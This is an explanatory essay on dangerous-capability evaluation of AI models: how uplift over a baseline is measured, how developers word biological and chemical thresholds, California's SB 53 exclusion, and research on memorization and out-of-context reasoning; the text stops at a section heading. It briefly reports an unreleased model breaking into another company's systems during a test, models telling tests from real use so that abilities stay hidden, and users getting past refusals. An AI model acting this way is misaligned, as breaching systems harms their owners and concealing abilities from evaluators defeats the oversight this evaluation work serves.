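# Judging what an AI model could produce from its training knowledge, and what that adds for someone seeking to do harm

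## What evaluators are asked to judge

Dangerous-capability evaluation means finding out what serious harm an AI model could help someone do, ideally before its developer releases it. These models are large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time and learn to do so by training on a large part of what people have written down. That training text includes pharmacology textbooks, software manuals and journal articles, and some of it would help a poisoner or a saboteur. The developer must say how harmful the model's worst answers would be, even though nobody there wrote the answers and no index lists them.

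Evaluators are asked to judge what a model would produce if it did not refuse and somebody used it as well as possible, and what the same user would have managed without it. Ordinary use of the model shows neither. The quality of an answer does not determine how much it adds. A perfect answer adds almost nothing if any library also gives it, but a mediocre one may help a person who would otherwise have given up on the first day. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, frames the question as how much closer the model moves a particular actor to a specified harm, given the money, skill and materials that the actor already has.

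Much of the older evidence is about the model and leaves out the user. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, and they tend to stop once the harmful text appears. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming reports seldom cover what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

### Where a model's knowledge comes from

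The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. By the end of pretraining, the weights hold a broad stock of information, though not as text that anyone could open and read.

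Post-training comes next. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and rounds in which the developer rewards the answers people prefer and penalises others. A model also learns refusal at this stage, which means declining requests that its developer regards as harmful.

Pretraining gives a model knowledge of chemistry before anyone trains it to decline questions about poisons, so a model that declines may well still contain everything needed to answer. Users also sometimes get past refusals. Laboratories therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version that they never trained to refuse and keep inside the company.

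Training knowledge is what a model can state or work out from its training without looking anything up, including conclusions that no single document contained. The same answer can also draw on text the user pasted into the prompt and material the software around the model fetched from the web. Most people use a model only through a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

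An evaluator can learn little from a test result without knowing whether the model had search turned on. If a good answer came from a web page, the user could perhaps have found that page too, and the model helped only by finding and explaining it. If the answer came from the model's weights, the knowledge is available to anyone who has them, including anyone who downloads them when a developer publishes a model openly. Removing documents from the training data changes what a model learns, but not what it can look up later.

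### What a model does and what it can do

Evaluators want to know what a model is able to do, and a refusal shows only how it behaved. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a careful account of how ability and behaviour are related. Roughly, they say that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and the word does not imply that the model has a will. More exactly, a model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions (the wording of the prompt, the method of picking each next word, the software around the model) under which its output reliably succeeds at the task, across the relevant questions, whenever the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task.

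When a model politely replies "I can't help with that," the best explanation is that it declined the task. It did not attempt the task and fail, so the refusal is no evidence that it lacks the ability.

The definition also makes an ability easier to establish than to rule out, because it asks only for *some* set of conditions. One set in which the model reliably succeeds is enough, while a hundred failures rule out only the conditions that somebody tried. This is why evaluators speak of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance, and of best attainable performance, the highest level they can bring a model to with a stated amount of that work. The amount matters because enough further training could teach a model things it never knew, and at some point the tester is adding an ability rather than uncovering one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture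 and weights, so on their account a fine-tuned model is strictly a different model, though an attacker who can do the fine-tuning has no reason to care about the distinction.

A correct answer can also mislead evaluators. If a model has been instructed to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer correctly when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, but this doesn't show that it can add. Harding and Sharadin propose varying the input. If the model can add, its answer should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when the question is reworded. This check also catches a model that has only memorised a published test and its answers.

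If a model has memorised the answers to test questions, its score overstates how well it can reason about new ones. But a poisoner who needs one particular fact can use it whether the model memorised it or derived it. Evaluators of dangerous knowledge therefore have to consider both recall and reasoning, which a single score usually doesn't separate.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than the same person would achieve without it. If p0 is the success rate without the model and p1 is the rate with it, uplift can be expressed as a difference, p1 − p0, or as a ratio, p1 / p0. Both measures are in use, and they can give very different impressions of the same facts, as these invented figures show.

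| Success without the model (p0) | Success with the model (p1) | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4 | 600 |
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3 points | infinite | 3 |

In both of the first two rows, the model makes success four times as likely, but it adds two hundred times as many successes per attempt in one row as in the other. An estimate of expected harm should use the difference between the success rates, multiplied by the number of people who would try. A smaller difference can produce more successes if enough people try. A gain of 0.3 points among 100,000 amateurs yields 300 more successes, while a gain of 60 points among 50 specialists yields 30. Even a gain of 0.3 points matters when a single success could kill thousands.

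Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless recommend the ratio as the main measure. It is easy to explain, and because it has no units, it can be used to compare studies that scored performance in different ways. When the user could have done nothing alone, the ratio goes to infinity, and they propose treating this as a sign of a newly created ability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

That reading is risky with small samples. Suppose 20 people work without the model and 20 with it, and the true success rate is 5% in both groups, so the model adds nothing. There is still about a 23% chance that nobody succeeds without the model and at least one person succeeds with it, which makes the ratio infinite. The ratio also has a ceiling. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect, for example, a fivefold gain, but if the measure is a success rate and more than 20% of people succeed unaided,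 a fivefold gain is impossible.

Some studies report a ratio of odds, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the internet group had succeeded. The success rate with a model would then be about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The two ratios are roughly equal only when success is rare.

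*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" to "uplift" as its main label, because "uplift" presupposes that people do better with the model, when they may do the same or worse. It also lists competing uses of the term, such as OpenAI's rare use of it to mean the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human user in the comparison. The objection that the word presupposes improvement is fair, but safety researchers are unlikely to stop using it, and it does no harm as long as p1 − p0 can be zero or negative.

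These judgments depend on p0, which in turn depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and information that evaluators assume the user has without the model. Evaluators can't observe p0 for someone who used the model, because that person can't also attempt the same task for the first time without it. They have to estimate it from other people.

### Why the judgement is hard

Nobody has read all of a model's training data, since reading just one billion examples at one a minute, day and night, would take about 1,900 years. Automated filters help, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. Outsiders know even less, because developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Even a complete reading would not show what the model could produce, because the model may fail to learn some of the material,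 or may combine scattered pieces into something that no author put together.

Testing has a different problem. A poor result may be the tester's fault, either because the prompt was clumsy or because the model refused and someone scored the refusal as ignorance. Models also now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which could hide an ability altogether. Adding a safety margin isn't enough to correct for these errors, because tests can also err in the other direction. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which good results on tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

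Even a true answer may be useless to the person who receives it. In CSIS's example, someone with an accurate explanation of uranium enrichment still needs centrifuges, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. It is also hard for a novice to tell which parts of an answer are false. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers who had an AI system received invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which caused them considerable confusion, though an expert grading the same text might have considered the errors minor.

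In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Their evidence did not show that the models would help.

### From a classroom to randomized trials

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and widely noticed test with human participants, held in a course at MIT in 2023. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent one hour asking chatbots for help towards causing a pandemic, then reported what they had obtained. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make the most dangerous agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The method they describe supports a much weaker conclusion. They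 call it a qualitative classroom exercise, without replicated prompts or detailed records. There was no comparison group working without chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the chatbots' contribution cannot be isolated even within a group. The exercise showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss such matters with non-scientists, but not what the same people would have found in an hour of searching.

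Over the next three years, researchers began to supply the missing comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, described the usual design in August 2025 as a treatment group with AI tools and a control group with basic internet access. It warned that people in the control group might use commercial chatbots after hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices on computer-based work, but a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The difficulty of learning hands-on skills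 through chat may therefore explain only part of the result, and the rest may reflect weaknesses in those models that later ones may not share.

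## Stating the claim: which user, which harm, compared with what

"AI could help terrorists make chemical weapons" is a reasonable worry, but no experiment could confirm or refute it as stated, because almost any result is consistent with it. A model that tells a chemist something she already knew could be said to have helped her, and one that fails to help a schoolboy might still help a graduate. To test the worry, an evaluator has to specify who the user is, what harm the user is trying to cause, and what the user would have had without the model.

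The worry might then become the claim that a person with a science degree, working alone for six months on a small budget, is at least twice as likely to produce a known chemical weapon with this model as with the internet of 2021. Unlike the original worry, this claim can turn out to be false. Nobody can test it directly either, but an evaluator can now recruit people with science degrees, decide what they may use, and give them a proxy task, which is a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one.

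Most of the detail comes from a threat model, a description of who would do the harm, by what steps and with what resources. Small changes to it can reverse the result. If the user is an experienced chemist instead of a graduate, the gain may shrink because the chemist already knows more, or grow because the chemist can act on advice that a graduate would misunderstand. If the harm includes using the substance as well as producing it, a model that helps greatly with production may add almost nothing, because the user still fails at a later step.

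### How developers word their thresholds

Developers publish claims of this kind as capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. "Counterfactual assistance" is another name for uplift. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

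The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold for existing kinds of weapon and another for new kinds. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on its models.

| Threshold | User | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
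| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a new or regulated biological one without human help | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Developing and deploying a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The same team with only the best AI models of 2023, which would need to recruit a world-leading specialist |

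OpenAI's High threshold and CB-1 are similar, but CB-1 also requires help with deployment, so a model that helped a science graduate make a known agent but not use it would reach High and not CB-1. A bigger problem is that CB-1 doesn't state a baseline. A chemistry textbook "significantly" helps a graduate compared with no textbook, so evaluators have to decide what to compare the model's help with, and two careful evaluators could reach opposite verdicts from the same results. Neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" comes with a number, so whoever runs the test has to choose one, such as "at least twice as likely".

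The two companies come closest to agreeing about the user. Both thresholds describe someone with at least some training, so the non-scientists in the 2023 MIT classroom exercise were less skilled than that.

CB-2 has the most carefully specified comparison, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to fit the threat model better. Anthropic has also narrowed what the policy covers. An earlier version had the same description of the user but included nuclear and radiological weapons.

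Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still covers all four kinds of weapon. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum abilities a model would need for them. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Later in the process, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other companies' models can already do.

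OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and the security of training environments, but set no new thresholds. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the framework of April 2025. It does not appear to have published a replacement by late November 2026, so the comparison with 2021 still stands.

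### Choosing the baseline

A model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of novices succeed at a proxy task with a new model, while 10% would have succeeded with only the tools of 2021 and 25% with everything else available today, including other companies' models. The model's uplift is then threefold (20 percentage points) against the 2021 baseline and 1.2-fold (5 percentage points) against today's. The first figure is larger because it includes the 2.5-fold improvement from other tools that became available after 2021 (2.5 × 1.2 = 3).

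The baseline also determines how large a trial has to be. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 per group. A trial with 60 people per group and today's tools as its baseline would probably find no significant effect, and readers could mistake this for evidence that the model adds nothing.

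With a fixed baseline year such as 2021, evaluators can compare a result from 2026 with one from 2028, and a series of small improvements by different companies shows up as a large total. If the year is before capable chatbots, the comparison also captures what AI as a whole has added. OpenAI seems to want this, since it tracks a category of danger only if the danger is "net new", meaning that the same people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021) and no frontier AI.

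The success rate for 2021 has to be estimated, because an evaluator can't recreate that year's conditions. They can block chatbots, but can't easily remove five years of new papers, web pages and software, or make participants forget what chatbots taught them before the trial. The comparison also includes the effects of everything else that has improved since 2021, such as cheaper equipment or better online courses, in the model's measured effect. And as time passes, a 2021 baseline becomes less useful to a developer trying to predict what releasing one more model would change.

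The usual baseline in trials is today's internet without AI. Evaluators can more or less provide it, and it separates AI's contribution from other progress since 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a similar comparison for its lowest tier of weapons risk. A model belongs in that tier if it has minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or gives experts only minor help. For the next tier, though, the baseline is the tools of 2021. If the public web has improved enough since then, a model could fit both tiers because it offers little beyond today's search engines but a good deal beyond those of 2021.

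It is also getting harder to give participants an internet without AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and ordinary web pages contain AI-written text. Some participants also use a chatbot at home without saying so.

A real attacker in 2026 would use other AI models too, so including them in the baseline gives the best estimate of what one more release changes. A fair comparison has to account for the safeguards on other companies' models, because an attacker gets only what those safeguards let through. Comparing the helpful-only version of a new model with the public version of a rival's will make the new one look more dangerous than it would be on release, while assuming that attackers can get everything out of the rival's model will make the new one look too harmless. It also matters whether the rival's model will still be available next year. A company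 can withdraw or patch a model that it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The developer's own previous model is the easiest comparison, since the developer already has it and can run the same tests on both. It helps the developer decide whether a new version needs a full evaluation. It doesn't measure uplift, because a model that is barely better than its predecessor may still help far more than a library would. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can also miss the combined effect of many small improvements. Google partly guards against this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment of its critical capabilities, so that five successive improvements of 5% each count as about 28%.

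A human expert is a different sort of baseline because it is something the model might replace. If lack of expertise is the main obstacle, as Anthropic assumes for new weapons, a model that can stand in for a specialist removes it. This baseline also doesn't rise every time a company releases something. But most attackers have no specialist to consult, so comparing the model with one doesn't show what they could do without the model. A model well below an expert's level may still double a novice's chances of success. And a model that beats experts on written questions may still fail to notice, as an expert colleague would, that the equipment was set up wrongly.

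### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. In the invented example, the developer could argue that novices already have a 25% chance of success and the new model raises it only to 30%, so withholding it would prevent few attacks and deprive everyone else of a useful tool. The argument is stronger if another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers would use that one instead. Google accepts this reasoning when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It regards the risk added by its own release as "likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards.

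Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It used to commit to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now gives more weight to the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Its policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

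Small increases can compound into a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2, together they raise it by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, and a 10% chance of success becomes 62%. The sixth release takes the rate from about 25% to about 30%, as in the example. Each of the ten developers can truthfully report that its release added very little, and can cite the earlier releases as its reason for going ahead.

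A defender of the marginal standard can accept the arithmetic and still deny that it gives any one company a reason to withhold its model. If the sixth developer doesn't release its model, the other five remain available and the success rate stays at 25%. Getting back to 10% would require all of them to act, which is a job for governments. Anthropic has proposed something similar for the industry, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

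This reply treats the other releases as fixed, but often they aren't. The seventh developer may be waiting to see what the sixth does, and companies can still improve the safeguards on models they host. A second model of equal ability also adds something, because the two make different mistakes and a user can check one against the other. Each extra service also gives an attacker another chance to get past the safeguards. If each service independently lets a certain dangerous request through 10% of the time, an attacker who tries five services has a 41% chance of succeeding.

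A baseline fixed at what people could do with the tools of 2021 also has a drawback. As ordinary models improve, nearly all of them will exceed it, including models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. Strict safeguards on all of them would hinder many biologists and chemists and stop very few attackers.

OpenAI sensibly uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has reached the High threshold, and considers other companies' conduct only when setting safeguards. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

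The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because it lets outsiders see the standard falling. The other conditions would not stop it from falling. A company that always stays a little more careful than its least careful rival will lower its standard as that rival does. Once the rival has raised the overall risk, each further reduction can look small by comparison.

Developers could avoid much of this argument by publishing both figures. In the example, the threefold gain since 2021 is the better guide to whether the ability needs safeguards, and the 1.2-fold gain over today's tools is the better guide to what withholding this one model would achieve. Publishing only the 1.2-fold gain would leave out the more worrying figure.

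### California's exclusion for public information

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, uses a baseline that excludes AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must contribute by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This harm threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

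The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The statute defines a foundation model as any general-purpose model, of any size, that learned from a broad data set and can adapt to many tasks. A developer therefore can't rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot, or a small model that anyone can download, gives the same answer. In the series of ten releases, the tenth model would be compared with much the same sources as the first.

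The baseline can still change over time, because people copy chatbots' answers onto websites. It is unclear from the wording whether such a page counts as a source other than a foundation model, and the question will come up more often as these pages multiply.

The harder case is an answer made up of public facts that only the model has gathered, checked and put in order. Suppose a task depends on 40 public facts, and a diligent novice gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the novice gets all 40 right only about 13% of the time. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time gets all 40 right about 67% of the time. With the model's answer, the novice is about five times as likely to have all 40 right, even though every fact was already public.

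The exclusion is better read as applying when somebody has already published something close to the compiled answer, such as a handbook or a review article. Applying it fact by fact would exempt the whole answer, along with nearly everything else a model can recall, because developers train their models largely on public text. Little would be left for the words "expert-level assistance" to cover. Applying it fact by fact also means ignoring the word "form". If the public version consists of 40 facts in 30 places, mixed with errors that a novice can't recognise, a finished, reliable compilation is not available in a substantially similar form.

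Some cases will be borderline, such as when a review article contains 35 of the 40 facts. An evaluator could test these cases by giving one group the public sources and another the model's compilation, then measuring how much better the second group does. If the groups do equally well, the public sources and the compilation are similar in the way that matters for safety, though a court need not adopt that test.

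The exclusion also covers only information, so it would usually not apply when a user describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong. That answer could not have been in any library beforehand, even if the general principles are in textbooks.

OpenAI draws the line slightly differently. Its framework, written partly to comply with SB 53, lists gathering public information "within distinct domains" as an example of the lowest tier of risk. More surprisingly, its examples for that tier also include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures, both of which a novice would badly need. The next tier includes accurate, detailed information that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or from manuals. A compilation that a novice could not have checked alone seems to belong in this higher tier, but a developer could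 find wording to support placing it lower.

The choice of reading affects what the public learns more than what companies may release, because SB 53 does not forbid anyone to release a model. It requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and a summary of the results for each new frontier model, so a risk that falls under the exclusion can be left out of those summaries. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. That exception might well protect a developer that sincerely adopted the fact-by-fact reading.

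New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, appears to contain the same exclusion. The policy analyst Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. But her summary of California's exclusion shortens its final words to "another source". Under that wording, a rival's chatbot would count as a source, so a developer could exclude a risk because a competitor had already created it.

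## What can and cannot be inferred from the training data

Before testing a model, a developer can search its training data for each fact that a dangerous task requires, but the results do not reliably show which of those facts the model can produce. The model may have failed to learn a fact that appears in the data, and it may give a correct answer that appears in no document.

One harmless example is the secret name of the firm that supplies a part for a new phone. If the training data include a leaked memo naming the firm, the model can recall the answer. If one page gives the factory's town and another lists that town's only electronics firm, the model has to combine the two facts. If the data contain only thousands of shipping records whose dates and weights fit just one firm, the model has to infer the answer, which none of the records contain. Searching the data for the firm's name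 would find the memo. It would also find the page that lists the firm, but wouldn't show why that page matters, and it would miss the shipping records.

### How often a fact appears

The training data are most informative about what a model can recall. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies found a strong correlation between how often a passage occurs in the data and how much of it a model reproduces. A large model has almost certainly learned a fact that appears in ten thousand documents, but if the fact appears in only two or three, the count is very little help in judging whether the model learned it.

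Counting how often a fact appears in the training data is also hard, because the same fact can appear in different words or another language, and some documents will have it wrong. Some sources may also influence a model more than others. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer by Evans (2026), cites evidence that a model more readily absorbs a claim from a reliable source than from an unreliable one.

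Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate what a model learned from one particular document from what it could have picked up anywhere. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares models that trained on a document x with models that did not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A is the training procedure, and M is how accurately the model predicts each next fragment of x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The subtraction has the same form as uplift, with a document in place of the AI model.

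Training a separate pair of models for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 of the 400 had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. Accuracy on a news report about a school that suspended a pupil was 28 percentage points higher among the models that had trained on it than among those that had not. For a notice about share options, one of many from the same template, the difference was 4 percentage points.

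A document can score low even when the model has learned the fact it contains. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so all 50 score near zero. Among documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of duplicates was −0.39. Some garbled documents also scored low, but because even the models trained on them could not learn them. To find out whether a model could produce a fact without its sources, a developer has to leave the whole group of documents out of training at once.

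Researchers can use the same 400 models to trace where an answer came from. Counterfactual influence replaces the x in M(A(S), x) with another text, such as a passage a model wrote, and measures how much better models predict that text if they trained on x than if they did not. The strongest influences Zhang and colleagues found were between near-identical articles. Two different reports of the same turkey meat recall had an influence of only 0.036. They suspected that larger models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no wording. They could not test this because their models had only 112 million parameters (adjustable weights).

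Nobody will train hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so the main alternative is influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its output would shift if one document had counted slightly more in training. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found these estimates computationally demanding and fragile. In March 2026, Evans described them as increasingly practical and scalable because of work that followed a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues. A developer can use them to rank the documents that contributed most to a worrying answer. But the method requires an existing answer, so it can't list dangerous answers that nobody has yet asked for. It also requires the training data and the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have.

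### Combining separate facts

A list of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Nobody can check them all for dangerous combinations, so an evaluator has to assess how readily a model combines facts in general.

Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model draws conclusions from facts that are in its training data but not in the prompt. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989, it has presumably combined two facts internally.

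"Presumably" is needed because a right answer can have a simpler cause. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could guess correctly without knowing the year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

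*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was learned in pretraining. They also did well with two invented facts when they could write out the intermediate step.

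Later models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2025 using facts the models already knew. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Results on abstract relations are weaker. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports tests in which models learned in training that a < b and b < c, then had to judge whether a < c. The models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently.

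Someone seeking dangerous help has no reason to forbid written reasoning. Once a model has written down the first fact, the next step takes only ordinary reasoning. The low scores in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An evaluator should assume that a capable model can combine most short chains of facts that it can recall, and that the harder part, for the model or the user, is working out which facts to combine.

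### Conclusions that no document contains

A developer could try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every document that contains it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar system, which filters out documents containing information used as a stand-in for knowledge of biological threats. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could reconstruct a deleted fact from hints left in other documents.

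In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. The statements gave only distances and compass directions between the coded city and other cities, with random errors of up to 200 km in the distances. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers then asked which city the code stood for, without including the statements in the prompt or allowing written reasoning. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Given a choice of five foods, four of them from nearby countries, the models assigned 57% probability to the local one, compared with 20% for random guessing.

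| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a coded city | Which city it was | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of coins | Whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8 | Low accuracy on direct questions |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 coded functions | The definition of each | Right for most simple functions, weaker on more complex ones |
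| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions with no labels | Which two functions | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |

The coin task needed the most evidence, because telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips and each training example contained only one. When asked directly, every model favoured 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly, and the researchers used this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models' weights therefore held information from scattered documents, though a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed.

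GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

They also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, again without written reasoning, and GPT-3.5 did worse than it had after fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore can't clear a set of documents by pasting a sample into a chat and seeing that the model draws no conclusion from it.

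### Later work, and what the model is doing

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested inference to the best explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The model then saw a conversation in one of the three styles and had to give its own name. After German replies it answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It failed with the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three, so this is weak evidence for a general ability.

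A second experiment gave some support. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with a vowel. A model already trained on the description of Axolotl took four rounds to reach the level that an ordinary model reached after seven.

Other results from 2025 show that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its answers on many others. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several. In one, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names, and it began to answer questions in general as if it were living in that century. A search of the training data for suspicious content would not have flagged the bird names.

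*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful account of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a model with public weights, using a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In most tasks, the add-on shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same direction wherever it acted, even while the model was processing an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call such a shift a steering vector, because it pushes the output towards some concept. When Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, with no other change to the model, it produced the same kind of generalisation.

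They tentatively suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept and that fine-tuning only finds the direction towards it. Training on distances would then attach the label "City 50337" to the model's existing representation of Paris. The mistake about Ankara is consistent with this, since a famous city would be an easier target than a less famous one. The effect was also fragile. It nearly vanished on the city and function tasks when they trained add-ons throughout the model instead of in a single layer, and every method they tried failed on a task with a hidden trigger.

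### From Paris to dangerous knowledge

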